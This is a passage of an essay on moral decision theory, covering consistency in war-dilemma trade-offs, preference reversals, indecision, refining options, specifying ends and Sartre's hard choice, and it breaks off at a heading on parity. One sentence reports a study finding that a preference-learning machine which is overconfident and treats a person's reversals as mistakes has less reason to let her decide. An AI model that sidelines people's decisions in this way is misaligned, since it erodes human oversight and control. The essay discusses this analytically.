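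### Checking the answers for contradictions

On a graph with the number of civilians spared on the horizontal axis and the number of soldiers saved on the vertical axis, the outcomes available in one scenario lie on a line that slopes downwards, because sparing more civilians means saving fewer soldiers. Economists draw the same kind of line for a shopper who divides a budget between two goods, and they check the shopper's choices with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks x at least as high as y, the axiom forbids any choice showing that she strictly prefers y to x.

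Suppose that 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians are at risk, and a subject saves all the soldiers. She could have saved 3 million soldiers and spared 2 million civilians instead, so her choice implies that she prefers saving 6 million soldiers to sparing 2 million civilians alone. In another scenario, with 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians at risk, she spares all the civilians, although she could have saved all the soldiers. This implies that she prefers sparing 2 million civilians to saving 6 million soldiers, which contradicts her first choice. No single ranking can produce both choices, because the lines for the two scenarios cross and each choice lies below the other scenario's line.

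This reasoning assumes that saving more people in one group is always better if the number saved in the other stays the same. Guzmán and colleagues needed some assumption of this kind, because otherwise any set of answers could have come from a person who was indifferent between all the outcomes. They also assumed that people need at least as many extra soldiers saved to make up for each further civilian death as for the one before.

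Violations add up quickly because the axiom also covers chains of choices. A single cycle through five outcomes counts as 15 violations, and a subject could commit up to 152 in one frame. Guzmán and colleagues compared their subjects with three groups of simulated ones. The first group answered at random. Those in the second copied the answer of a randomly chosen real subject in each scenario, so they responded to the numbers as people did on average but had no ranking of their own. Those in the third gave the answers of a perfectly consistent subject with one random change. The table shows how many in each group never violated the axiom.

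| Group | Basic frame | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 77–78% | 77–78% |
| Subjects who compromised | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| Subjects who switched between the extremes | 53% | 67% | 54% |
| Simulated, random answers | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Simulated, answers copied from different subjects | about 0% | 1% | about 0% |
| Simulated, consistent apart from one change | 39% | 39% | 36% |

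The experiment cannot establish that people are as consistent as the top row suggests. Subjects who spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios, or saved every soldier in all of them, could not have violated the axiom. In the basic frame, 31 per cent of subjects did one or the other, and they made up about two in five of those without violations. When the soldiers had volunteered, 46 per cent did so, making up about three in five of those without violations.

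The subjects who compromised are therefore a better test. About six in ten of them never violated the axiom, and about nine in ten violated it no more than seven times, whereas simulated subjects who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. The real subjects were also more consistent than the simulated subjects with a single random change. Many people therefore trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives consistently, at least while the story and the form of the question stay the same.

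### Weights that change with the story

Guzmán and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to civilians. If c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved and α the weight on civilians, their formula for the rightness of an outcome is approximately

R = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s).

With a plain weighted sum, one of the two extremes would always score at least as high as any compromise on the line between them. Taking square roots means each further life saved in a group adds slightly less to the score than the one before, so a compromise can score highest.

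The estimated weight on civilians was 0.61 in the basic frame. It fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, the fitted formulas imply saving about 49 per cent of the soldiers in the basic frame, 61 per cent if the civilians had supported the war and 26 per cent if the soldiers had volunteered.

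These weights fit the average answer to each scenario and need not describe any individual subject. The averages could have looked much the same if every subject had chosen only extremes, but different subjects had switched from sparing civilians to saving soldiers at different rates of exchange.

Seventy-eight per cent of subjects changed some of their answers between frames. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a ranking for the situation at hand and then discards it. The changes mostly made moral sense. An incoherent change would be, for instance, to spare more civilians if those civilians had supported the war than if they had opposed it. Sixty-nine per cent of subjects never made an incoherent change, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of simulated subjects who copied other people's answers.

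Each person might still have one large ranking in which the death of a conscript and the death of a volunteer are different outcomes. The coherent changes are compatible with this, but nobody had to choose between outcomes from different frames, such as saving a million conscripts in one war or a larger number of volunteers in another. The experiment is therefore evidence of a ranking within each frame, but it does not show whether those rankings are part of a single one.

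The options in the war dilemma are also unusually easy to rank, because both values are measured in lives and the instructions state how many soldiers each civilian death will save. A woman deciding what to tell her friend about his novel has no such unit for comparing honesty with kindness.

### Whether intuition produced the consistency

The instructions asked people for what they felt was right, even if they thought something else was right. Guzmán and colleagues attribute the consistency to intuition and argue that deliberate reasoning could not have produced it. The 21 scenarios contain 29 different outcomes, and a person checking each answer against the earlier ones to avoid contradictions might have to remember up to 435 comparisons. They think the only sure way to avoid contradictions by reasoning is to give the same extreme answer every time. Economists have done that in similar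 experiments, and admitted afterwards that they wanted to avoid embarrassing violations.

However, a subject could compromise without contradiction more easily by saving half the soldiers and sparing half the civilians every time. On each line, the number of soldiers saved multiplied by the number of civilians spared is greatest at the halfway point. She would therefore behave as if she ranked outcomes by that product, and would never violate the axiom even if she forgot all her earlier answers. In the scenarios that offer only extremes, she could always spare the civilians.

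This rule cannot explain the average answers, because people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some of the consistent compromisers may have followed a similar rule, and a person can adopt such a rule by deliberating. No group received instructions to reason about the dilemma, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning would have made people more or less consistent.

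The test also assumes that people can compare every pair of outcomes. Suppose a subject is sure that sparing one civilian matters at least as much as saving 1.5 conscripts and no more than saving three, but cannot be more precise. If each civilian death saves two soldiers, she has a preferential gap between sparing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers. If she spares the civilians whenever she is in doubt, she will give the same answers as someone who values a civilian at exactly three soldiers and breaks ties in favour of civilians, so she will pass the test perfectly. If she picks arbitrarily, she may fail it. Her answers do not reveal the gap in either case.

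### Judgements that reverse with the question

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, varied how they asked for a judgement. Across six studies, a total of 719 participants judged two ways of sacrificing one person to save others. One was to kill the person directly and save many. The other was to kill the person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and save a few.

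Landy and colleagues found that people rated the direct killing as worse than the other act when they judged the two separately, but as better when they judged them side by side. This reversal appeared both between different groups of people and within the same people. No single number for each act can fit both results.

A defender of a single ranking could say that people use the rating scale differently in the two cases. Someone who sees only the direct killing may compare it with other killings she can imagine, much as a person may call one mouse large and one elephant small without thinking the mouse is bigger. On this view, people who rate the two acts separately are not ranking them against each other.

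This reply works less well for the other reversals. Landy and colleagues compared direct choices between the acts with a matching task, in which people typically supply a number that would make two options equally good. Both tasks require people to consider the two acts together, yet people judged the direct killing the better act more often in matching than in choosing. They also favoured it more often in matching than in rating, and both results held when the same people did the different tasks.

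The findings of Guzmán and colleagues and of Landy and colleagues can both be correct, because the subjects in the war dilemma answered the same kind of question throughout. A person may be consistent over 21 sets of numbers and still reverse her judgement when the task changes. Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some of their moral judgements in the moment, which agrees with the idea of a temporary ranking. Whether soldiers volunteered is morally relevant, and a larger ranking could accommodate judgements that change with it by treating the deaths of volunteers and conscripts as different outcomes. But it would be much harder to defend a ranking in which an act is better or worse depending on whether an experimenter asks for a choice or a number, because that difference is morally irrelevant.

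The tendency to reverse correlated with Faith in Intuition, a measure of how much people trust their gut feelings. This is some evidence against the view that intuition keeps moral judgements consistent, but it does not show that trusting intuition causes the reversals or that careful reasoning would prevent them.

### What a forced answer hides

In the war dilemma, no one could answer that they were undecided. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what researchers lose when they require a choice. In one example, a trolley will kill either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers, and in another it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Someone might be unable to decide in either case. She has strong reasons on each side in the first, which Flanigan and Si call conflict, and almost no reason on either side in the second, which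 they call indifference.

Their model therefore keeps the reasons for each option separate. Suppose that only two things matter, saving more people and saving one's family, and that each has a weight of 0.5. Each option then scores 0.5 in the choice about the mother and 0 in the choice about the sandwich. The difference between the scores is zero in both choices, but their total is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The person is in conflict when the total is large and the difference is small relative to it, and indifferent when the total is small.

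The statistical models that researchers usually fit to forced choices, such as the Bradley–Terry model, use only the difference in value between the two options. If a person values both options equally, these models predict that she is equally likely to pick either one, whether the choice distresses her or she does not care about it. Her answers therefore cannot show which is true.

Flanigan and Si use "indifference" more broadly than the sense that a utility function represents. Adding one more stranger to the 1,000 would probably not end the conflict, and making one sandwich slightly fresher might not produce a preference. Both cases could pass the small-improvement test for a preferential gap, but they differ in how much is at stake.

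Flanigan and Si's model gives every priority an exact weight, so one could add up the scores and rank all the options. However, they do not treat that ranking as the person's preferences. On their account, someone can have exact weights and still be unable to reach a decision that she would regard as having moral authority.

Some evidence from real people suggests that such conflicts are common. Flanigan and Si re-examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants each talked through three choices between patients who needed a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live ten more years and a patient without dependents who would live 20, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen of the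 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in two or more of their three choices. But people also hedge and change their minds on the way to a firm preference, so these signs do not establish that the participants had gaps. Nor do the experiments Flanigan and Si cite, in which participants often reported indecision when given the option.

Someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare may also reverse her choices and appear to make mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a machine that learns a person's preferences from her choices and can either act for her or let her decide. If the machine treats her reversals as mistakes and its estimate of her preferences is overconfident, it has less reason to let her decide.

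The usual model of such mistakes assigns each option a value and adds random noise to each value. Someone choosing between two equally valued options picks each half the time, but if the values differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise, they pick the better option about 92 per cent of the time. The small-improvement test can therefore help to distinguish a gap in the ranking from noise around equal values, which repeating the original question cannot do.

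Flanigan and Si used computer simulations to estimate how much is lost when undecided people are forced to choose. They gave simulated people exact weights on five priorities, and a program estimated those weights from forced choices. When the simulated people were undecided, they tossed a coin, followed the most heavily weighted priority that clearly favoured one option, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Choices based on them lost only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the value at stake on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst cases.

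The program learned faster when the simulated people could say they were undecided. In one comparison with a moderate amount of indecision, its error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 with forced answers. Having people also say whether they were in conflict or indifferent made almost no difference, so that distinction hardly helps to estimate a person's weights, though it matters for understanding her values. The simulated people always had exact weights and reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they were undecided to avoid the effort of deciding.

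### Values that concern a whole policy

Even when a person has no trouble deciding what she wants overall, her answers about single cases can reveal nothing about some of her values. Flanigan and Si prove this for values, such as equality, that concern how a rule treats people across many cases.

Their example has two recipients and two goods. Suppose a charity manager must assign two deliveries of food to two food banks, one in the north and one in the south. She cares mainly about equality, so she wants each to get one delivery. She also slightly favours the northern food bank because her brother runs it. A researcher asks her only where the first delivery should go. Equality favours sending it north if the second is going south, and south if the second is going north. Without knowing where the second will go, she finds that equality supports both answers equally. She therefore says north,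 for her brother's sake, and says the same when the researcher asks about the second delivery.

From these answers, the researcher would infer that she wants both deliveries to go north. But suppose equality has a weight of 0.9 and scores 1 if each food bank gets a delivery and 0 otherwise. Favouring her brother has a weight of 0.1 and a score equal to the share of deliveries that go north. Sending one delivery to each food bank then scores 0.95 in total, while sending both north scores 0.1. Asking more questions about single deliveries would not help, because she would give the same answers if she did not care about equality at all.

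The proof assumes that she gives equal consideration to every way the other cases might turn out. If she knew or guessed where the other delivery was going, equality could affect her answer. But the researcher could not then interpret her answer without knowing what she had assumed.

Single-case answers can also misrepresent a value that they do reflect. Suppose she thinks that the north should receive 55 per cent of deliveries and the south 45 per cent, and judges an allocation by adding the squared differences between the actual shares and these targets. With only two deliveries, sending one to each food bank is best, with a total of 0.005, compared with 0.405 for sending both north and 0.605 for sending both south. Sending a delivery north therefore reduces the total by 0.6 if the other is going south, while sending it south reduces the total by 0.4 if the other is going north. If she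 gives these two possibilities equal weight, she will answer north for each delivery, even though sending both north is much worse by her own standard than sending one to each.

The manager has a complete ranking of the possible allocations in both examples. But if she followed it and sent the first delivery north and the second south, an observer who treated the two deliveries as the same choice made twice would record a preference reversal.

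## Resolving a conflict by describing options and ends more finely

Someone who weighs her values takes her options as given, but she may have described them too roughly. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker find a rare wild orange and both want it. They can fight over it or divide it, and whatever one gains, the other seems to lose. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind for its zest. "Dividing the orange" covers several acts, and one of them gives both people what they want.

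A person whose own values conflict may be in the same position. The woman whose friend had written a boring novel scored option A, telling him so, at 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness. She scored option B, praising the two good chapters, at 2 for honesty and 7 for kindness. But there are many ways to tell him that the novel is boring, and some are much kinder than others.

### What an agent gains by splitting an option

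London and Mohseni use Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's form of decision theory, in which acts, facts and outcomes are all propositions. "I tell him the book bored me" would be true in many situations, so the woman can split it into narrower propositions, such as "I tell him in private" and "I tell him in front of others." These two then replace the original on her list of options, because telling him at all means telling him in one of these ways.

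Her score for the original option should be the average of its versions' scores, weighted by how likely she would be to carry out each. She can't calculate this in advance, because she doesn't know which versions she will think of or how she will score them. London and Mohseni therefore require only that her present score match the average she expects to find. If u1 and u2 are the scores of the two versions, and q is the chance that she would carry out the first if she chose A, then

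U(A) = E[q·u1 + (1 − q)·u2],

where E stands for the average over all the results she thinks possible. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle. Someone who expects to think better of an option after a closer look should already think better of it, though any particular split may still surprise her.

Their first theorem is that she should expect her best option after the split to be worth more than A is worth now. This holds if A is currently her best option, she might have carried out either version, and she thinks the versions may differ in value. The larger of two unequal numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, and after the split she can pick the better version. For example, suppose honesty has a weight of 0.4, so A is worth 5. She might think there is an even chance that the two versions, which she was equally likely to carry out, will be worth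 7 and 3, and an even chance that both will be worth 5. Her best option would then be worth 7 or 5, which is 6 on average.

If the first version is better, choosing it gains her (1 − q)(u1 − u2) compared with leaving the matter to chance. This gain is small when q is close to 1, so she gains little by planning the tactful wording if she would have found it anyway as soon as she saw her friend's face.

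Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni prove that if every split takes the same effort, and the expected gain shrinks towards zero with each one, she should continue until the expected gain from the next split isn't worth the effort. The gains may not shrink steadily, because some distinctions are useful only in combination. For example, telling him early may seem no kinder than telling him late until she also thinks of offering to help him revise.

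The first theorem assumes that each option has a single score, but someone torn between honesty and kindness has no such score. She can still apply the same reasoning to every weighting of the two that she has not ruled out. Where A is best, she expects to gain by splitting it. Elsewhere she can't do worse, because she can still choose B. So if reflection takes no time or effort, she can see that it is worthwhile without knowing how much honesty counts against kindness.

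### Finding a version that is better on every value

The second theorem concerns conflicts in which each option is better on one value. Here the reflection principle applies to each value separately. London and Mohseni say that an option multi-value dominates the others if none of them beats it on any value and it beats them all on at least one. A person who finds such an option can choose it however she weights the values.

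Suppose the woman splits A by occasion. She could go through the book with her friend in private, showing him where it dragged and offering to help, which scores 9 for honesty and 7.5 for kindness. Or she could announce at a dinner party that it bored her, which scores 7 for honesty, because he would learn less, and −1.5 for kindness. If she is equally likely to do either, the averages are 8 and 3, her original scores for A. She could instead split A into a careful letter, which scores 9 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and a hurried phone call, which scores 7 and 2. The averages are again 8 and 3.

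| Option | Honesty | Kindness | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (praise the good chapters) | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| A before any split | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| First split: private talk | 9 | 7.5 | 7.95 | 8.25 |
| First split: dinner party | 7 | −1.5 | 1.05 | 2.75 |
| Second split: letter | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Second split: phone call | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The private talk is both more honest and kinder than B, so the first split resolves the conflict. The second split does not, because the letter is more honest than B but less kind. It still brings the woman closer to a decision, because A beat B only at weights above 0.4, whereas the letter beats B at every weight above 0.3. She had already narrowed her weight to between 0.3 and 0.5, so only a tie at 0.3 keeps her undecided. A split can therefore settle a choice without producing an option that is best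 on both values, if the person has already ruled out enough weights.

According to the theorem, if the results the person considers possible include a whole region in which some version of A dominates, then splitting A has a positive probability of revealing a dominating version. The premise nearly contains the conclusion, because treating such a region as possible means giving it some probability, which could be only one in a million.

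London and Mohseni consider the premise mild. They argue that it fails only if the person is certain that no version could dominate, and that this certainty would require precise knowledge of how her values apply to the versions. But knowing a rough limit is enough to be certain. If the woman knows that any frank verdict will hurt her friend more than praise would, she knows that no version of A can be kinder than B.

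The reflection principle also limits what she can hope to find. Her original kindness scale had a minimum of 0, so if two equally likely versions have an average kindness of 3, neither can score above 6, which is still below B's 7. The first split succeeded only because the scene at the dinner party scored below 0. She might instead discover that A is kinder on average than she thought, but then she must also have allowed for disappointing results that would balance this one.

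Splitting works best when the two values depend on different features of an option. London and Mohseni show that when two people bargain over something, the more differently they weight its parts, the more they gain from dividing it finely. They gain nothing if they weight the parts alike. In the woman's case, honesty depends mostly on what she tells her friend and kindness largely on how she tells him, so she may be able to improve one without spoiling the other. But no choice of words will help if he is hurt simply by learning that the book is boring. A finer description would not have done much for Jean-Paul Sartre's student either, because he could not both stay with his mother and leave to join the Free French. The person must also be able to choose between the versions. Splitting A by whether the friend is in a good mood would produce very different scores, but the woman doesn't control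 his mood.

Even a successful split leaves some pairs unranked. Someone who has ruled out no weights can choose the private talk, but she still can't rank the remark at the dinner party against B, because the remark is more honest and B is kinder. If a private talk became impossible, she would have to compare those two. And since she didn't have to weigh honesty against kindness to make her choice, she has learned nothing about how to weigh them when another friend shows her his paintings.

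### Making an end more specific

So far the woman has kept her values fixed and looked for better ways of acting on them. She can also ask what honesty and kindness require of her. Philosophers call this specification. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates it with Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without stopping or changing on the way. A commuter might agree at once that someone should build it, but nobody could have ordered a single part from that description, because the designers still had to decide what exactly they wanted.

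In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms and distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds of reasoning. In deduction, a person applies a fixed rule to a case, and in means-end reasoning, she looks for a way to bring about a fixed end. When she specifies an end, she replaces a vague end with a more definite one. Richardson thinks this is possible because the ends people start with are not absolute, meaning they need not apply to every possible act. If "be honest" meant "never leave anyone with a false impression", the woman could only obey or break it. If it is less strict, she can work out what it requires of her here.

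Richardson set out conditions for specification in a 1990 article, *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems*. The narrower norm must add something about what to do, or when, how or to whom, and the addition must be relevant to the original norm. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original.

Suppose a father wants to do his job well and to be there for his young children. Both seem to require his evenings, because his colleagues stay until eight and the children go to bed at half past seven. On reflection, he decides that being there for them means eating with them and putting them to bed, more than spending a certain number of hours at home. He also decides that doing his job well means finishing careful work on time, even if he spends less time at his desk than his colleagues. So he goes home at five and works for two hours once the children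 are asleep. He has not calculated how much work an hour with his children is worth, and he may never need to.

Specifying a value changes how each option scores on it. The woman might decide that honesty towards her friend means not misleading him about anything he will act on. If he wrote the novel for pleasure and has no plans for it, she can keep quiet about the dull chapters without misleading him in this sense. B's honesty score might rise from 2 to 8, the same as A's, and since B is kinder, the conflict disappears. If he is about to give up his job to write, the same specification counts heavily against B.

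Many bioethicists have adopted specification because principles such as respect for a patient's autonomy are too general to settle particular cases. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* describes this development and argues that nobody can fully state how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. If this is right, nobody can finish specifying a principle in advance, because new cases may always call for further clauses. A person could then resolve each conflict as it arose without ever ranking all possible options.

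### Whether comparison has to come first

*Value incommensurability* (1994), another chapter of Richardson's book, describes why reasoning about ends can seem impossible whether or not values have a common measure. If they have one, a person should just maximise it, and if they don't, she seems to have no rational way to choose when her values clash.

Millgram (2005), in *Commensurability in Perspective*, compares a complete common measure to the grid that artists use for perspective. With the grid, we can tell which of two objects in a picture is larger and how many times larger it is. In a 1997 essay, he argued that people achieve this comparability by deliberating and do not need it before they start. The father could not have said at the outset whether his work mattered more than his children's company, but by thinking about it he came to know that leaving at five was better than staying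 until eight.

In the *Introduction* to the volume containing that essay, Chang reports that Millgram thinks people can base a choice on what they have gradually learned from experience. The father might try each arrangement for a month and find that missing bedtime bothers him more than he expected, while nobody at work minds his absence.

Chang doubts that any account of this sort can work without comparing the options. Suppose someone chooses law over philosophy because a legal career expresses her understanding of what matters in life. If a career in philosophy would express that understanding better, her reason does not justify her choice. Chang concludes that a reason can justify a choice only because of how the options compare in the respect that matters.

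Chang's argument is compatible with the claim that comparability comes from deliberation. She asks what must be true of the options for a choice to be justified, while Millgram asks what a person needs to start deliberating. A person may therefore start deliberating without the comparison she will need to justify her choice. But neither argument shows that she will always reach one. Boot argues in *Problems of Incommensurability* that conflicting values often have no determinate weights, which may make it difficult to justify a decision completely and impartially.

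A comparison that someone reaches in one case may not extend to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who holds that two values can be incommensurable in the sense that no general rate of exchange between them covers all the situations in which both matter. The father can know how to spend his evenings without having a general rate for work against family, but if his firm offers him a post abroad, he will have to weigh the two again. The comparisons he makes case by case need not form a single ranking.

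### Whether the specified end is still the same end

People can also change an end while believing that they are only specifying it. If the father decided that being there for his children meant earning enough for their education, he could work until eight every night with a clear conscience. The conflict would be gone, but only because he had given up the time with his children that he wanted and used "being there" to mean something else.

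Chang describes a similar move in choices between options that are hard to compare. The judge of a piano competition must give first prize to the more talented of two pianists, Anastice and Beatrice, but cannot compare their talent. The judge could decide by asking whose phrasing is more delightful, or which winner would please the sponsor, who is Anastice's uncle. Chang calls this a common ploy. It may justify an answer to the new question, but Beatrice can fairly complain that the prize was for talent. The sponsor's wishes have nothing to do with talent, but delightful phrasing is part of it, so a judge who relied on phrasing alone might not notice that the question had changed.

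The condition that whatever satisfies the narrower end must also satisfy the original rules out the crudest replacements. A father can pay for a good school and never see his children, so earning money fails as a specification of "being there". The condition is less useful in subtler cases. Eating with the children and putting them to bed passes, but ten minutes with them at breakfast might also pass if "being there" is vague enough, and people specify ends because they are vague. This weakness matters because ethicists value specification partly for its stability. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) discusses specification as a method for keeping an ethical theory's later development and its application to cases firmly connected to the theory's foundations.

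A person may have good reason to abandon an end, and it is not a mistake to do so openly. But this resolves the conflict by dropping one side of it, and she needs a reason to drop that side rather than the other.

### What a ranking leaves out

To judge whether a specification is faithful, a person has to know why she held the original end, and a ranking of options does not contain this information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that someone ranks one option above another. "Thick" concepts such as health and beauty describe a thing as well as evaluating it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ordering captures the results of someone's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. An ordering cannot easily represent that she values honesty because it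 enables trust, or that she looks after her health to be there for her children.

Suppose two women both prefer telling the novelist the truth to praising him, one because honesty preserves trust between friends and the other because she thinks deception is disrespectful. If the novelist has a failing memory and will forget the conversation by morning, only the first woman's reason loses its force. They would therefore specify honesty differently, and nobody could have predicted this from their original rankings, which were the same.

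A defender of utility theory could reply that a complete ranking would include options as specific as telling the truth to a friend who will forget it, and that the two women's complete rankings would differ. Edelman and colleagues grant that a utility function could encode reasons, but only if it covered an impractically large set of possibilities. So their argument is more about what people can use in practice than about what numbers can represent. The reply also would not help either woman, because neither has yet ranked such specific options and each needs her reasons to do so.

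Reasons can also connect two values. Edelman and colleagues suggest that someone torn between honesty and tact might find a broader value behind both, such as respect for the people she talks to, that explains when each should come first. Respect might require the woman to tell her friend what he needs to know to improve the book, but allow her not to mention that she fell asleep while reading it. But if respect seems to require both complete frankness and complete gentleness, she still has to decide which comes first.

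Without reasons, it is also hard to tell whether someone's values have improved or merely drifted. On one view that Edelman and colleagues discuss, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission. The father improves his idea of being there for his children if he realises that he was counting hours spent in the next room with a laptop. His idea drifts if it shrinks whenever his employer asks for more. A record of his preferences would show a new ranking in both cases.

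Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct rankings partway through a decision. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. Combining the evaluations gives her an ordering that suits the context and may leave some pairs unranked. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may know exactly why she values freedom and security, specify both with care, and still be unable to rank the two countries.

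## Choosing when neither option is better: hard choices and moral dilemmas

Someone who has carefully specified her values may still be unable to rank two options and yet have to choose between them. *Existentialism is a Humanism* (Sartre 1946) gives the best-known example. During the German occupation of France, one of Sartre's students was living with his mother. The Germans had killed his elder brother in 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate with them, and he was his mother's only comfort. He wanted to avenge his brother by joining the Free French Forces in England, but he knew that his leaving, and perhaps his death, would plunge her into despair. Anything he did for her was sure to help. Joining the Free French would serve a cause far larger than one person's happiness, but he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in Algiers.

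Sartre's advice to the student was "You are free, therefore choose", and he argued that no moral doctrine could make the choice for him. Christian doctrine requires the student to love his neighbour, but it doesn't settle whether he owes more to his mother or to the people fighting for his country. Kant's ethics requires him to treat people as ends and never merely as means. If he stayed, he would treat his mother as an end but risk treating those who fought on his behalf as means, and if he left, he would do the reverse. The student then hoped to go by his feelings, and to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre objected that only staying could prove he loved her that much, so he couldn't use his love to decide. This goes too far, since the student could learn something about his love from what he had already given up for her. But those sacrifices were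 presumably smaller, and he couldn't learn from them whether love was the right thing to go by.

### Four accounts of what he could discover

Suppose the student prefers neither option, and would still prefer neither if the Free French promised him slightly more useful work. By the small-improvement test, he has a preferential gap. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, asks what makes such choices hard. Some philosophers think the chooser does not know how the options compare. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in these cases, Joseph Raz thinks the options are incomparable, and Chang thinks they are "on a par". The accounts differ over what the student could learn by further reasoning.

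| Account | How going compares with staying | What further reasoning could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic view | One is better, or they are equally good, but he doesn't know which | The answer, if he is capable of finding it |
| Vagueness (Broome) | "Better" has no sharp boundary, and this comparison falls in the blurred area | That there is no definite answer |
| Incomparability (Raz) | Neither is better and they are not equally good | That he has good reason for either act and no ranking of the two |
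| Parity (Chang) | They are comparable, but by a fourth relation | That they are on a par, so he may create a reason for one of them |

The epistemic view can explain why a slight improvement does not help the student choose. Suppose that, as far as he can tell, the value of going minus the value of staying is between −10 and 10. If going improves by 1, the range becomes −9 to 11, and he still can't say which option is better. The view also allows a complete ranking of the options' real values, even if nobody can find out what that ranking is.

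But ignorance alone would not give him a preferential gap. If he could put a probability on each possible difference in value, he could calculate the average, and he would be indifferent only if it were exactly zero. If it were, an improvement worth 1 would make going the better bet. Defenders of the epistemic view therefore have to add that he can't assign exact probabilities either.

Wang, who describes the epistemic view as a minority position, objects that the student would find the choice hard even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. An epistemicist can reply that the student would still not know how much each of these matters. Chang therefore turns to choices where the chooser has authority over the answer. A diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, who cares only about which tastes better to her now, may find neither tastier,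 and this may remain true after whipped cream has clearly improved the pie. Chang thinks the same can be true of more serious choices, such as between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

If Chang is right about the diner, a gap need not come from ignorance. But the student has no such authority over whether his mother's despair matters more than the war, so the example doesn't show that his gap comes from something other than ignorance. Chang also argues that people need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence given what is at stake. Someone on her way to work can be certain enough that she turned off the kitchen lights that she doesn't need to go back and check. She can likewise be certain enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. Chang accepts that higher stakes require more confidence, so this argument is weakest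 for choices like the student's.

#### Vagueness

Broome compares "better" with words such as "bald". Some men are definitely bald, some definitely are not, and for those in between there is no definite answer. His main argument, from a 1997 essay, concerns where the hard cases begin and end. It can be illustrated with a row of possible futures with the Free French, each slightly more useful than the one before, from the office in Algiers to a mission that saves hundreds of lives. Staying is better than the first future but worse than the last. Suppose that for a stretch in the middle it is definitely false that going is better and definitely false that staying is better.

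This stretch surely has no sharp boundaries. So near its upper end, it must be unclear whether going is better, but still definitely false that staying is better. Broome thinks even this much of an advantage is enough for going to be better. Going would then be better at a point where we assumed this was unclear. To avoid the contradiction, Broome denies that there is any stretch where it is definitely false both that going is better and that staying is better, and treats the whole middle of the row as vague.

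On one common theory of vagueness, each reasonable way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, and a comparison is definitely true only if it holds in all of them. This has the same form as the range of weights that the woman with the novelist friend left open. The student could reject some of these rankings by reasoning, but once only reasonable ones remain, he has no grounds for preferring one to another.

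Chang objects that if the matter were vague, it would be rational for the student to settle it arbitrarily, as an official might decide that twelve houses count as a village. The student's choice doesn't seem like that. Broome could answer that the difference lies in the stakes. The word "alive" may be vague when a patient's brain has almost stopped working, but that wouldn't make anyone want a doctor to settle the matter casually. Broome's argument is more open to doubt where it moves from a slight advantage to "better". Someone can accept that staying is definitely not better and still think it unclear whether going is better.

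#### Incomparability

Raz holds that it can be definitely true that neither of the student's options is better than the other and that they are not equally good. Broome denies this. The main argument for Raz's view is the small-improvement test. Raz also holds that reasons usually make several options eligible without singling one out, and that the agent is then free to take whichever she wants.

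Chang discusses Raz's example of a person who can have a pear or a banana and wants the pear. Raz does not regard wanting something as a reason to have it, so the want plays no part in comparing the fruits, and they are incomparable. He still thinks the want makes it rational to take the pear.

Chang replies that if the want was relevant from the start, the comparison already included it, and Raz is counting it twice, which is no more justified than counting the banana's potassium twice. If the want was not relevant, Raz has replaced the original choice with one in which wants matter, and in that choice the pear is better.

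Chang also holds that nobody can choose rationally between incomparable options. A rational agent who concludes that two options are equally good may pick either at random. But an agent can't reach any conclusion by reasoning about how incomparable options compare, and can only "plump" for one of them, which Chang regards as an act outside reason. She thinks Sartre saw his student as having to plump. But people choose careers, homes and partners as rational agents, so she infers that the options in these choices are comparable.

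Raz's supporters have a good answer to this. If the student stays because his mother needs him, he acts for a strong reason, and he has no stronger reason to leave. His act doesn't seem to fall outside reason merely because he could also have justified leaving.

#### Parity

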